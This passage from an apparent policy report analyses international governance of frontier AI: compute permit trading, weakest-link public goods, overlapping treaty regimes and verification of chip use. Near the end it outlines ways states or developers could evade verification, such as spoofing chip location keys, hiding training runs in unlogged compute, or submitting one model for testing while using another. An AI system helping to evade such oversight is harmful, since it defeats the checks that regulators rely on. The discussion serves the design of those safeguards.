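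A rule about internal models also needs a different legal target. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that the law should cover large developers instead of particular models or uses. They write that powerful systems now combine several models with other software, and that part of the risk comes from that software and from the computing power used to run the system. Rules for a whole company would apply to its security, experiments and unreleased models, and no one would have to decide which model was responsible for a danger. But these rules would miss a small company that made an unexpected advance, so a treaty might still need a compute threshold to find newcomers.

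### Can one developer's safety offset another's danger?

Imagine five developers, each with an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.9%

Now let four of them cut their risk to 0.1% and sell the improvement to the fifth, whose risk rises to 4.6%. The total is

1 − 0.999⁴ × 0.954 ≈ 5.0%

The trade leaves the world's total risk almost unchanged, because small independent risks add up much as tons of carbon do. The arithmetic therefore does not rule out a market in safety, and the trade would even save money if careful work were much cheaper for the four than for the fifth. It would fail for practical reasons, chiefly the difficulty of measuring risk.

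A power station can measure the carbon it emits, but nobody can measure whether a developer's annual risk of catastrophe is 1% or 0.1%, because ten years without a catastrophe are likely in both cases (90% and 99%). To show from experience alone, with 95% confidence, that the risk was no higher than 0.1%, regulators would need about 3,000 years without a catastrophe. They would therefore have to rely on the judgement of experts and of the sellers, who profit by exaggerating their own safety. If the four sellers had in fact stayed at 1%, the trade would have raised the total risk from 4.9% to 8.4%.

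The error grows when safeguards' failures are correlated. Suppose a developer relies on two safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. Both fail 1% of the time if their failures are independent, but 10% of the time if the same weakness defeats both. A developer that wrongly assumes independence would therefore face ten times the risk it estimated. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) makes this argument about safety techniques and concludes that one with unusual weaknesses can be more useful than a more reliable one that fails alongside the rest.

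Developers' failures may also be correlated. If all five use the same flawed training method and would fail in the same circumstances, the chance of a catastrophe equals the largest individual risk. The trade raises that from 1% to 4.6%, and the four sellers' improvements do nothing to offset the increase. According to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), faults that are tolerable in a single AI agent can also compound when many agents interact, so the risks measured by testing each developer's agents separately could not be added together.

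The remaining difficulty is that models may become dangerous only above some threshold of capability. Suppose the threshold is 80 on some scale, and five developers each have a model at 60. If four of them agree to drop to 50 and the fifth buys the right to reach 100, the average is still 60, but one model is now dangerous. A ton of carbon does about the same harm wherever it is emitted, but the harm from capability may depend more on who has it and how concentrated it is than on the total.

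### Could states trade compute permits instead?

Nobody can measure risk well, so a regulator might instead create a market in something it can count. Christoph (2026), in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, proposes tradable permits for training compute, modelled on the EU's carbon market. Cloud companies already record and bill computing time, so the amount used is easy to verify.

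The regulator would decide which training runs were high-stakes and cap the total compute available for them over a period. Developers would need tradable permits for each run, and independent evaluators would assign the run a risk multiplier. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need permits for 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP with a multiplier of 0.5, or 2 × 10²⁶ with a multiplier of 2. A developer could therefore save money by improving its safeguards. Random audits and rising penalties would enforce the system, and revenue from auctioning permits could pay for auditors and testing facilities in countries that lack them.

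Christoph acknowledges the limits of the analogy, writing that "Compute is not harm". *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) explains that a model's capabilities are an imperfect guide to its risk, and that training compute is an even less direct one. It recommends against using compute thresholds to decide whether a risk is acceptable. The Kimi and Grok models compared earlier had similar scores despite a hundredfold difference in compute, which shows how poor a guide compute can be.

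A cap on total compute also doesn't control how that compute is divided. Suppose five developers each hold permits for 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and four of them sell half to the fifth. The total is still 10²⁷ FLOP, but the fifth can now train a model with 6 × 10²⁶, three times as much as any of them could have used before. If danger depends on the most capable model, trading has increased it. The regulator would have to add a limit on each training run that developers could not raise by buying permits, and much of the safety would come from that limit.

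The cap would also have to fall by two-thirds a year to keep pace with better algorithms, according to the estimate that Scher and colleagues use. Expensive permits would speed up the search for efficient methods, a side effect that should worry a safety regulator. Bornstein and Bedi (2026) want this effect in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, because their market is meant to save energy and help universities and small companies compete.

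Permits would also miss much of what happens after training. *Beyond the Threshold* points out that fine-tuning a model, or connecting it to outside sources of information, can make it considerably more capable in ways that limits on training runs don't catch. A permit wouldn't show how well the developer guards the parameters or what its staff use the model for.

The risk multiplier is meant to fill some of these gaps, but it brings back the measurement problem. If evaluators assign 0.5 to a run that deserves 2, the developer needs only a quarter of the permits it should have. Christoph replies that bank regulators have the same problem when they make banks hold more capital against riskier loans, and that imperfect pricing is still better than none. The banking precedent is less reassuring than he suggests, because before 2008 American banks needed only a fifth as much capital for top-rated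 mortgage securities as for ordinary business loans, and many of those securities failed together when house prices fell.

Over-allocation could also be a problem. The EU issued too many carbon permits at first, and the price collapsed. Regulators later tightened the cap, and emissions under the scheme have fallen by about 47%, though other climate policies contributed. An AI regulator might not have several years to correct a similar mistake.

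States would have to agree on how to divide the permits before an international market could start. If they divided them by existing computing power, the United States would get about seven times as many as China, by Epoch AI's estimates. If the two countries got equal shares, American developers would have to buy permits from Chinese ones to train models in the United States, and Congress would be unlikely to accept such a treaty. Permits seem more useful within one country or among allies, where they could slow the growth of training and raise money for testing. Rules on security and internal use would still have to apply to each developer separately.

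### Weakest links, sums and best efforts

Whether safety can be traded depends on how developers' efforts combine. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, distinguished three cases. The amount of a public good may be the sum of everyone's contributions, the smallest single contribution (weakest link) or the largest (best effort, which he called best shot). Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, illustrates them with a city's defences. In the first case, the wall's strength is the sum of the builders' work. In the second, attackers can climb over the wall's lowest point, so the city's safety depends on the height there. In the third, there are several walls and only the highest one matters.

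Trading safety work makes sense when safety depends on the developers' total effort. If two developers need ten units of work between them, and a unit costs one developer 1 and the other 3, splitting the work equally costs 20. Having the cheaper developer do all of it costs 10, and the other can pay it for the extra work. This fails in a weakest-link case, where safety depends on the lowest effort, because ten units from one developer and none from the other give a minimum of zero. Varian shows that the best outcome then requires equal effort from everyone, however much their costs differ, which a common minimum standard can secure but a market cannot.

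Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, find all three kinds in AI safety. They treat the development of common assessment standards as a summed effort, basic safety and monitoring in every country as a weakest-link problem, and breakthroughs in safety techniques as a matter of best effort. The same sorting can be done for the dangers in a frontier treaty:

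| Kind of good | Example in frontier AI | Incentive to join | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed | Small, independent accident risks | Weak, because a state that leaves keeps the benefit of others' restraint | Free riding |
| Weakest link | Keeping the weights of a model that could design pathogens from being published | Strong, if every other state that matters joins | Doubt about the others |
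| Best effort | Inventing a reliable safety test | Weak, but one willing state may be enough | Waiting for someone else to pay |

The weakest link is the least careful developer capable of doing the damage. If five developers could publish a model that helps people make a pathogen, and four refuse, the fifth can still give it to everyone. A developer well behind them doesn't count until it catches up. The categories are also harder to distinguish when risks are very unequal. In the five-developer trade above, a treaty that eliminated all risk at the four careful companies would reduce the total only from 5.0% to 4.6%.

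#### What this does to the incentive to join

In the earlier ten-state example, the benefit depended on the states' total effort, and a state got 18 by leaving a full treaty but only 15 by staying. Suppose instead that restraint gives each state 20 if all ten practise it but nothing if even one races, and that practising it still reduces a state's payoff by 5. Each member of a full treaty still gets 15, but a state that leaves now gets 0. This is the assurance game from the start of the report with ten players, so the obstacle is each state's doubt that the others will show restraint.

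If a state thinks each of the other nine will keep its word with probability *p*, independently of the rest, it expects restraint to bring it

20*p*⁹ − 5

which is positive only if *p* is above about 86%. With a single partner the formula is 20*p* − 5, and 25% is enough. This is another argument for an agreement that concentrates on the few states hosting capable developers. As Varian finds, when developers' costs differ, adding participants makes a system more reliable if effort is summed but less reliable if the weakest link decides.

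Hirshleifer expected states or people to supply weakest-link goods fairly well, and best-effort goods badly. The experimental evidence on weakest links is mixed. Caparrós and Finus (2020), in *The Corona-Pandemic*, describe a game in which eight players each choose a number from one to seven. If everyone picks seven, each earns 130. A player who picks one is sure of 70, and a player who picks seven while someone else picks one earns only 10. Everyone does best when all pick seven, yet over repeated rounds the average falls below two. Small errors can explain this. If each of the other seven players has a 5% chance of making a mistake, there is a 30% chance that at least one will, so it is sensible to play safe with a low number.

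By contrast, Harrison and Hirshleifer's experiments in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods* strongly supported the optimistic prediction. Their players moved in sequence, which may account for the difference. Varian shows that when the second player can see what the first has done, both should reach the best outcome they would accept without help, because the first knows that the second will match it. If that carries over to states, a visible first step by Washington or Beijing on a weakest-link problem is less of a sacrifice than it looks. When effort is summed, moving in sequence doesn't help and can make things worse, since the first player may do nothing and leave the work to the second.

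A treaty also helped in the laboratory. In a version of the eight-player game, players could form a team that chose its number by unanimous consent, and only if every member confirmed. They confirmed in about 90% of cases, and the lowest number was then typically between four and seven. Requiring unanimity protected members from being the only one to make an effort, although such a rule usually seems likely to cause deadlock. A clause that delays a treaty's limits until both the United States and China have ratified it would work the same way.

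Uncertainty about where the danger begins is especially harmful here. *All It Takes Is One* (2021) compared summed-effort and weakest-link goods in experiments where players did not know how much effort would be enough. Uncertainty did not affect contributions when effort was summed, but it made weakest-link groups much more likely to fall short, because nobody could compensate for one low contribution. The climate experiments described earlier found that uncertainty did harm in a summed game, so the first result may depend on the set-up. Non-binding pledges made success more likely for both kinds of good, especially weakest-link goods, so the political declarations between Washington and Beijing are somewhat more valuable than their lack of legal force suggests.

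#### Unequal states

States that want different levels of safety need more than reassurance. Suppose A would choose a security level of 8 for its data centres and B would choose 3. Because only the lower level matters, A has no reason to go above 3 on its own. If each further step they take together gives A a net gain of 3 and B a net loss of 1, A can pay B enough to go higher that both gain.

Caparrós and Finus (2016), in *Public good agreements under the weakest-link technology*, prove a general version of this. Without payments, no treaty between unequal states improves on what they would do separately. With payments, even a treaty that includes every state can be stable. This is most likely when many states want a modest level of the public good and one or two want far more, because those one or two will pay the rest to provide more. The payers also have a reason to stay, since the others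 would return to their lower level if a payer left. In the summed example, by contrast, payments gave the payers a reason to leave.

This fits data centres in third countries rather well, because the United States or China could pay for inspectors and better security in Kazakhstan and would benefit from doing so. It is a poor fit for the relationship between the two powers, since neither is likely to pay the other to guard its most advanced models, and the state that cares less could use its veto to demand concessions on chips. The model also predicts that the treaties easiest to sustain tend to bring the smallest gains.

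Players in some experiments solved the problem by excluding careless neighbours from the group. That may work against a disease for a while, if a country can close its borders. But no state can be shielded from the effects of an AI catastrophe, and expelling a careless state from a treaty would not protect the others.

### Safety tools that states can share

Knowledge about safety is the main exception to all this. If a Chinese laboratory invents a better way to detect deception in a model, an American developer can buy it, license it or read about it in a paper. The best method matters more than the average one, so not every state has to contribute. An alliance or a single government can fund the work without waiting for a global treaty.

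States may still fund too little safety research. Suppose a testing method costs 6 to develop and is worth 2 to each of ten states. It is worth 20 in total, but no state would pay for it alone. If it were worth 8 to the United States, however, the United States would pay for it out of self-interest and the others could use it free. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that great powers may sometimes act this way. This kind of free riding is harmless, because a state that uses the method without paying for it makes everyone safer.

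Some safety research also makes models more capable, which Blomquist and colleagues call the "safety-capability paradox". They think developers can fairly cleanly separate capability from tests of safety properties, tools that detect harmful output, procedures for responding to incidents, access controls and shutdown mechanisms. They see a closer connection between capability and research on aligning advanced models, methods for supervising systems that people cannot easily check, and general improvements to reliability. They count tools for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, among those that developers might credibly separate, but warn that a better understanding of models could allow riskier applications.

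For the research that is hard to separate, they suggest using trusted intermediaries or disclosing the principles without the sensitive details. Rival governments could start with the easier list. Sharing a procedure for shutting down a runaway agent reveals little, and neither side has to verify anything about the other to benefit.

A shared tool still protects people only where developers use it. Inventing a monitor for AI agents is a best-effort problem, so one good team may solve it for everyone. But each developer decides whether to install the monitor on every internal system and leave it on when it slows research. Free tools lower the cost of compliance. In the example of the unsold model, a tool that cut this cost from $4 billion to $2.5 billion would bring it below the $3 billion at stake in a company-wide ban, and the threat of a ban would start to work.

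## Does belonging to several regimes weaken compliance?

Countries such as Kazakhstan that belong to both Pax Silica and WAICO have no contradictory duties yet, because neither group regulates frontier training. If both groups adopted rules, a country could promise the United States to do something it had promised China not to do. Similar overlaps have arisen in trade, farming and climate policy, and political scientists disagree about whether they make states less likely to keep their agreements.

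### What a regime complex is

A regime complex is a set of partly overlapping international arrangements on one subject, none of which has authority over the others. Raustiala and Victor introduced the idea in *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources* (2004), a study of who owns the genes in seeds and wild plants. For centuries anyone could take these genes freely. By the late 1990s most governments claimed wild plants as national property and gave companies rights over improved varieties. Five arrangements shaped this change: a treaty on plant breeders' rights, the UN Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), a network of gene banks, the Convention on Biological Diversity, and TRIPS, the WTO's agreement on intellectual property. No organisation had the authority to decide which of them prevailed.

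Keohane and Victor (2010), in *The Regime Complex for Climate Change*, place regime complexes in the middle of a range that runs from a single organisation setting comprehensive rules to institutions with few or no links to one another. They expect a single organisation to emerge only when nearly all the most powerful states want similar things, and otherwise expect states to form smaller clubs with partners that share their aims.

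Disagreement therefore often causes regimes to overlap, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of overlap on compliance. States that disagree about a problem would probably comply less even under a single agreement.

International work on AI already fits the description of a regime complex. *The AI governance regime complex* (Geith, 2026) surveys the field and finds a variety of new and partly overlapping arrangements. *Global AI governance* (Roberts, Hine and colleagues, 2024) calls it a weak regime complex because a few of its bodies build on one another's work but most operate separately.

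### How overlap can weaken compliance

Forum shopping means taking an issue to whichever of several bodies with a claim on it is most likely to give the preferred answer. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) describes how rich countries did this with intellectual property. They kept the issue away from the UN's trade and development conference, tried to move it to the World Intellectual Property Organization, and finally took it to the WTO. Poorer countries pursued the opposite aims through the Food and Agriculture Organization, which they dominated, and through the biodiversity convention.

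The WTO and the biodiversity convention had broadly the same members, yet their rules on intellectual property diverged. Raustiala and Victor attribute this to who attended the talks. Trade and finance ministers ran the WTO talks and environment ministers ran the biodiversity talks, so the same government could support different rules in each. The same could easily happen with AI if a country's trade ministry negotiated in Pax Silica and its digital ministry in WAICO.

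States can also choose which body judges them. *The Politics of International Regime Complexity*, by Alter and Meunier, introduces a case study by Judith Kelley on election monitoring. She found that governments chose the monitors they thought would judge them most favourably, made it very hard for unfriendly ones to work, and used conflicting reports to defend suspect elections. A state whose developer had failed one safety institute's tests could similarly ask a friendlier institute to repeat them.

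States sometimes write a rule in one forum to undermine a rule in another, which Raustiala and Victor call "strategic inconsistency". Developing countries did this when they secured wording in the biodiversity convention that seemed to put conservation and development ahead of patents. A government that dislikes a duty under one treaty can then claim to be following another.

Overlap also lets states evade a treaty's purpose without violating its text. In Alexander Betts's case study, European governments set up separate forums on migration and used them to stop potential refugees from reaching European territory, where they could have claimed protection under refugee law. The text of the refugee rules did not change, and critics could not easily say which institution was responsible.

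A rival regime can also reduce what a state loses by leaving. Suppose one group's benefits are worth 10 to a state and another group offers a substitute worth 8. A state expelled from the first group then loses only 2, so the threat of expulsion deters very little.

Powerful states have the most freedom to choose among regimes. *The power and peril of international regime complexity* (Drezner, 2009) argues that complexity may well benefit them more than others. They can pay for lawyers and send delegates to every meeting, and Cihon and colleagues note that the United States led most successful moves from one forum to another. The United States also arranged for India, which had never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, to obtain nuclear fuel and technology through separate deals, an exception to the practice of denying such supplies to countries outside the treaty. Keohane and Victor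 count the arrangement as a contribution to climate policy because they expected it to reduce India's emissions greatly.

### How overlap can strengthen compliance

Officials who meet in several forums have more reason to keep their word in each. Alter and Meunier point out that the same office, or even the same person, often represents a country in many technical negotiations. This can build trust and make a reputation for reliability more valuable. Christina Davis, who wrote the symposium's study of trade, suggests that breaking one agreement may damage a state's standing in the others. This is still a hypothesis, but it plausibly applies to the few dozen people who handle AI diplomacy.

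States can also link penalties deliberately. Suppose a state would gain 5 by breaking agreement A and 1 by breaking agreement B, and would lose benefits worth 4 in each case. If the agreements are separate, it breaks A and keeps B. If breaking either one ends both, it would lose 8 and gain at most 6, so it keeps both.

The link backfires if the temptation to break A is too strong. If breaking A were worth 9, the state could gain 10 by breaking both agreements, so it would also break B, which it would have kept if the two had been separate. Washington and Beijing would therefore risk losing their incident channel if they tied it to limits on training, because a dispute over training could close the channel when they needed it most.

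Another advantage of having several regimes is that one institution can make progress when another is stuck. According to studies that Keohane and Victor cite, the Montreal Protocol did much more to limit warming gases than the Kyoto Protocol, although its purpose was to protect the ozone layer. The World Bank organised a fund against deforestation while UN talks on the subject stalled. But the Montreal Protocol also encouraged companies to replace CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons, which are powerful greenhouse gases. Its members did not agree to phase these down until 2016, almost three decades after the treaty was signed.

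The value of smaller clubs is harder to judge. In the 2000s the United States formed a partnership on clean technology with five Asia-Pacific countries, including China and India. Cihon and colleagues cite a claim that it helped by obtaining voluntary commitments from countries with no emissions limits under the Kyoto Protocol. Keohane and Victor write that it never reached its potential, partly because some members of the Bush administration opposed any effort to reduce warming, which made partners doubt the benefits on offer. A club led by a government divided about AI safety could have the same problem.

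Overlapping bodies can eventually develop common rules. The international gene banks let anyone use their seeds, but the biodiversity convention gave states control over their own plants. At first the banks tried to ignore the new rule or to separate seeds collected before 1992 from those collected after. Separating them was expensive and nearly impossible, because a modern crop may descend from dozens of strains. In 2002, governments agreed on a treaty that created a shared pool for 35 food and 29 feed crops, with companies paying part of their profits into a common fund. Raustiala and Victor see this as part of a pattern in which states adopt vague rules, discover the conflicts when they apply them, and then negotiate a solution. That process took about ten years for seeds, which is far too long for a technology whose leading models change within months.

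None of this research measured how often states complied before and after an overlap arose. The six case studies rely on judgments about what would probably have happened without the parallel institutions, which nobody can observe. Alter and Meunier draw no general conclusion about whether complexity helps or harms, but they expect it to matter little where states agree and much more where they disagree. If they are right, overlap would do little damage to shared methods for testing models but could seriously weaken limits on training.

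### What treaty law does when duties conflict

A national court can usually resolve a conflict between two rules by asking which ranks higher. *Article 30. Application of successive treaties relating to the same subject matter* explains that international law has no central legislator and no complete ranking of treaties. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties instead provides a few rules for resolving conflicts between treaties. The United States has never ratified the convention but accepts many of its provisions as customary law, which binds states without a treaty.

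Under Article 34, a treaty creates no duties or rights for a state outside it unless that state consents. China, for example, could not demand that the members of an American-led chip treaty keep their promises to one another.

Article 30 covers successive treaties on the same subject:

- If one treaty states that it gives way to another, the other prevails.
- If every party to the earlier treaty has also joined the later one, the later treaty prevails wherever the two are incompatible.
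- If only some have joined both, the later treaty prevails between those states. Between a state in both and a state in only one, the treaty they share applies.

The last rule determines which treaty governs each relationship, but the state remains bound by both treaties. If it cannot comply with both, it has to breach one and is legally responsible for that breach.

Under Article 41, some parties to a treaty may change it among themselves if the treaty allows this. If the treaty neither allows nor forbids it, they may do so only if the change does not affect the other parties' rights or duties and does not undermine the treaty's purpose. They normally have to notify the other parties.

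According to *ILC Report on “Fragmentation” is Out and Favors Close WTO-International Law Link* (2006), a study for the UN's International Law Commission accepted that some WTO members may agree to restrict trade among themselves, contrary to WTO rules, as long as they respect everyone else's rights. Members of an AI treaty could therefore accept bans on one another's uncertified products. They would still need a WTO exception to ban products from a WTO member outside the treaty.

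### A data centre in two blocs

Suppose a country belongs to both blocs and has a large data centre full of American chips. In 2027 it joins a chip treaty with the United States that requires it to report every three months where the chips are and who rents them. In 2028 it joins a data treaty with China that bars it from giving a foreign government information about a data centre's customer unless that customer's government agrees. A Chinese developer then rents half the chips, and the Chinese government refuses permission to report this.

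Neither treaty prevails overall. The country owes Washington the report because they share only the chip treaty, and it owes Beijing secrecy because they share only the data treaty. The treaties' dates would matter only between this country and a neighbour that had also joined both. The later data treaty would then apply between them, so neither could demand the names of Chinese customers from the other, but both would still owe Washington the full report.

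Article 30 arguably does not apply, because chips and data are different subjects. Even if it does not, the country would still have made two valid promises that it could not both keep, and the Vienna Convention does not let it use its own data protection law as an excuse.

#### Who could punish the country

If the country withheld the report, the United States could suspend the chip treaty between them, including any promise to supply chips, provided that the breach was serious and specially affected the United States. The other members could suspend or end the treaty by unanimous agreement. If the country sent the report, China would have the same remedies under the data treaty. Neither power could use a treaty it had not joined, but both could withdraw benefits that no treaty guaranteed. For example, China could cancel investments, and the United States could refuse the next export licence.

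The country's choice would depend on the size of these losses and on how likely each government would be to notice a breach. Suppose American chips are worth 10 to it each year and Chinese investment is worth 6. Washington would notice a missing report at once, so the country would lose 10 by withholding it. Beijing might have only a 50% chance of discovering that the country had sent one, so reporting would carry an expected loss of 3. The country would therefore do better to report honestly than to refuse openly.

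The country could do better still by cheating quietly. If it left the Chinese customer out of its report and Washington had a 20% chance of finding out, its expected loss would be 2. Without the data treaty, the country would lose nothing by reporting honestly, so the conflict between the treaties has given it a reason to lie.

#### How drafters could change the result

The simplest remedy is a conflict clause. If the data treaty had a clause giving priority to safety reporting, the country could send the report without breaching either treaty. China would have accepted that clause when it joined. If the chip treaty instead gave priority to the data treaty, the country would again breach neither, but developers could avoid reporting by renting chips through a country in both blocs.

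A clause claiming priority over all other treaties is much weaker, because states outside the treaty never agreed to it. If both treaties claimed priority, the country would still face conflicting obligations. Drafting is difficult even when states want to avoid a conflict. The negotiators of the Biosafety Protocol, which covers trade in genetically engineered products, argued at length over a clause to protect WTO rules, and Raustiala and Victor report that lawyers still debated whether such clauses work.

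Mutual recognition would let each bloc accept the other's checks as equivalent to its own. United Nations University recommends it for core safety standards and compares it to the common standards that made shipping containers interchangeable. In the chip example, an inspector whom both powers trusted could examine the customer records inside the country, so the customers' names would stay there. Washington would receive a certificate that the chips were where they should be and that no customer had used them for a prohibited training run.

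Separate inspections by each bloc work only if they are about equally strict. Suppose inspectors trained by one bloc find 80% of violations and those trained by the other find 40%. If data centres can choose their inspectors, one with violations to hide will choose the second group and halve its chance of being caught. Joint inspections would avoid this, but they would require trust that the two powers lack.

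| Terms of the treaties | Duty to the United States | Duty to China | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict clause | Report the customer | Keep the customer secret | The country must breach one treaty |
| Data treaty gives way | Report the customer | None that prevents the report | No conflict |
| Chip treaty gives way | None for protected customers | Keep the customer secret | No conflict, but a loophole |
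| Each claims priority | Report the customer | Keep the customer secret | The country must breach one treaty |
| Mutual recognition | Provide the certificate | Keep the customer's name in the country | No conflict if both trust the inspector |

At present the legal position would be simpler. Pax Silica works through political declarations, so any binding duty under WAICO would be the only legal one, but the country might still put Washington's wishes first to protect its chip supply. Washington can also act without a treaty by making location checks a condition of the export licence, which would leave the company that bought the chips to deal with the conflict.

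### One central body or many

A central organisation could prevent some of these conflicts by writing both sets of rules. Cihon and colleagues examined the history of trade, environmental and other institutions to decide whether AI needs such an organisation. A central organisation can have influence beyond its own subject. The WTO, for example, is so powerful that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of breaking its rules. Attending the meetings of a single organisation also costs less, which matters to governments and charities that cannot send experts all over the world.

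The main disadvantages of a single AI organisation are delay and the consequences of failure. In 1947 about twenty countries took eight months to agree on tariff cuts of 26%. The Uruguay Round, which began in 1986 and had 125 participants, took 91 months to agree on cuts of 38%. Companies can also lobby one organisation more cheaply than ten, although a system of ten favours those rich enough to lobby them all. If a single organisation failed publicly, governments might lose confidence in later and better proposals.

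Cihon and colleagues concluded that a well-designed central body could be best but that a bad one could be worse than fragmentation. They recommended watching whether existing bodies contradict one another, coordinate their work and fill gaps in the rules. Six years later, these bodies rarely contradict one another, largely because they have few demanding rules, but the gaps on training and internal deployment remain.

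Most later writers prefer several institutions. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicts separate institutions for scientific assessment, common standards, access to AI's benefits and collective security. Each could have members suited to its task, and some could start without a treaty. The paper also warns that rivals such as the United States and China may create competing bodies to weaken existing ones, and it recommends wide participation on some subjects to limit this.

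Roberts and colleagues favor strengthening existing institutions. They distinguish between geopolitical obstacles, such as the fear that a rival will gain an advantage, and institutional ones, such as outdated procedures and overlapping mandates. Better coordination would help mainly with the institutional obstacles. States may do little even after they agree. All 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted its recommendation on AI ethics in 2021, but fewer than a quarter had worked with the agency to put its policy tools into practice when Roberts and colleagues wrote.

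Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, make the most optimistic case for having many institutions. They compare AI governance to the internet, where data can take another route if one connection fails, and where technical standards have worked for decades without a central authority. They argue that several bodies working in parallel can respond faster, test different approaches and carry on if one of them fails.

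The comparison with the internet suits technical standards better than limits on AI development. A network operator follows the internet's protocols because its computers could not communicate otherwise, so nobody has to enforce them. A developer that ignored a training limit, however, would gain an advantage. Experiments in governance are also less attractive if one failure could cause a catastrophe. Kerry and colleagues acknowledge that AI raises much broader policy questions than the internet's technical standards do. They add that no wide consensus on military AI is possible until the United States and China agree.

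*Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (Villalobos and Maas, 2024) considers a framework convention, which lies between the two positions. States would first adopt a general treaty and then negotiate protocols on particular subjects. Raustiala and Victor note that such a system has a clear hierarchy, so its members could settle conflicts between protocols more easily. The hierarchy would not help with a conflicting treaty outside the framework, such as the data treaty in the example.

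Chatham House, a London think tank, gives reasons to doubt that institutional structure is the main problem. It argues that the United States has no incentive to restrain its companies through a treaty when it could regulate them at home, and that China cannot accept outside access to confidential model weights and training processes. If both positions hold, neither a central organisation nor a network can produce an enforceable limit on training. A network could still develop tests and report incidents, which favours starting with several bodies, but a limit on training would eventually need one text that both countries accept.

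### Would exclusive membership help?

The US government wants countries to choose between Pax Silica and WAICO. Exclusive membership would prevent the conflict over the data centre, because no country could owe incompatible duties to both groups. It would also stop members from turning to the other group for a more lenient inspector, and members would know whom to blame for a breach.

Requiring countries to choose one group could weaken the threat of expulsion, however. Suppose Pax Silica is worth 10 to a country and WAICO is worth 8, and a member of both gets both benefits because they are different in kind, such as American chips and Chinese investment. A country in both groups would lose 10 if Pax Silica expelled it. A country that had given up WAICO to join Pax Silica could join WAICO after being expelled, so it would lose only 2. Exclusive membership therefore deters cheating best when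 the rival group would refuse to admit an expelled member, but WAICO is open to any state.

Some countries would also choose the other side. If ten countries belonged to both groups and 60% sent complete chip reports, six would do so. If exclusive membership raised that share to 90% among those that stayed in Pax Silica, but four countries left, the number would fall to between five and six. At these rates, exclusivity produces more complete reports only if more than two-thirds of the countries stay. The compliance rate would look much better in either case, because it would no longer include the countries that had left.

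The result also depends on which countries leave. Losing a country without large data centres would hardly matter, but one with cheap electricity and 100,000 chips could give developers a place to train models outside the rules. Kelley's study of elections suggests that this danger is real. She thinks fewer states might have allowed election monitors in at all if the UN had become the leading monitor.

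TRIPS shows when an all-or-nothing offer can work. Governments that wanted the WTO's trade benefits had to accept its intellectual property rules too, and no other organisation could offer comparable access to markets. Pax Silica has a similar advantage only until Chinese chips catch up. After that, countries that Washington has forced to choose may have little reason to stay.

Exclusive membership would also not affect the most important states, the United States and China, because each already belongs to only one of the groups. Overlapping duties therefore do not explain their lack of restraint. Countries in both groups could help them by hosting joint inspections or regular meetings between their officials.

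A narrower rule could prevent conflicting duties without making countries leave either group. Under Article 8 of NATO's founding treaty, members promise not to make any international commitment that conflicts with it, but they may join other organisations. A chip treaty could include the same promise and name the duties that matter most, such as reporting and access for inspectors. Kazakhstan could then remain in WAICO, but it would have to refuse a data treaty that made no exception for chip reports.

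## Could a secret breach be caught in time?

Reporting duties and inspections deter cheating only if other members are likely to discover a breach while they can still act on it. The response window is the time a compliant state has to act before a rival's secret breach gives the rival a decisive advantage. David Sacks doubts that the United States could verify a Chinese promise at all. But even reliable inspections would be of little use if they took two years to uncover a project that could be finished in one.

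### Checking declared data centres

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors must confirm that declared chips were used only as their owner reported, and that the state has no undeclared chips. The first task is easier because inspectors know where to go.

Foreign inspectors could begin by counting the chips in data centres. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think this could start immediately if governments let the inspectors in. The inspectors would also install cameras to check that no chips were removed.

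Chips might eventually reveal their location by replying to signals from several servers, which would time the replies. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers a server within two milliseconds is at most 300 kilometres from that server. Each chip would sign its replies with a secret key, but anyone who extracted the key could make another machine answer in the chip's place.

Inspectors can know where chips are without knowing what they are used for. A data centre could therefore keep a log of every job and show that the unexplained hours are too few for a banned training run. The unexplained share would have to be small. At half capacity, 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips perform about 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations a month. If inspectors confirmed 95% of the log, the other 5% could still account for 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is more than the proposed superintelligence ban allows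 for a whole training run.

Inspectors could test the log by rerunning a sample of the recorded jobs and comparing the results. They would need a data centre that both governments trusted with the developer's models and data, which nobody has yet built. A cruder method is to slow the connections between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and very slow links to everything else. Such a group could answer users' questions but could not efficiently join thousands of other chips in a training run. Inspectors would not have to read any code, and existing equipment would need only minor modifications.

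Other proposals attach a monitoring device to each chip or build one in. The device could save snapshots of the chip's memory to compare with the log, and a sealed case would destroy the chip if someone tampered with it. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that one version, which owners could add to existing chips, would take less than two years to design and test.

Rival states would also have to trust whoever made the device. *Part III* of a series on such hardware (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) suggests fitting two processors, one from each bloc, and locking the chip if their outputs differ. Inspectors would then test random samples from the factory. If they examined one device in every 1,000, they would have a 63% chance of finding at least one of 1,000 fakes.

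A developer could also evade a treaty that makes training depend on safety tests by submitting one model for testing and using another. A sealed area of the chip, running only code that both sides had approved, could confirm that the two models were identical without revealing either. Scher and Thiergart expect simple versions of this check soon but doubt that existing chips could withstand an attack by a capable state.

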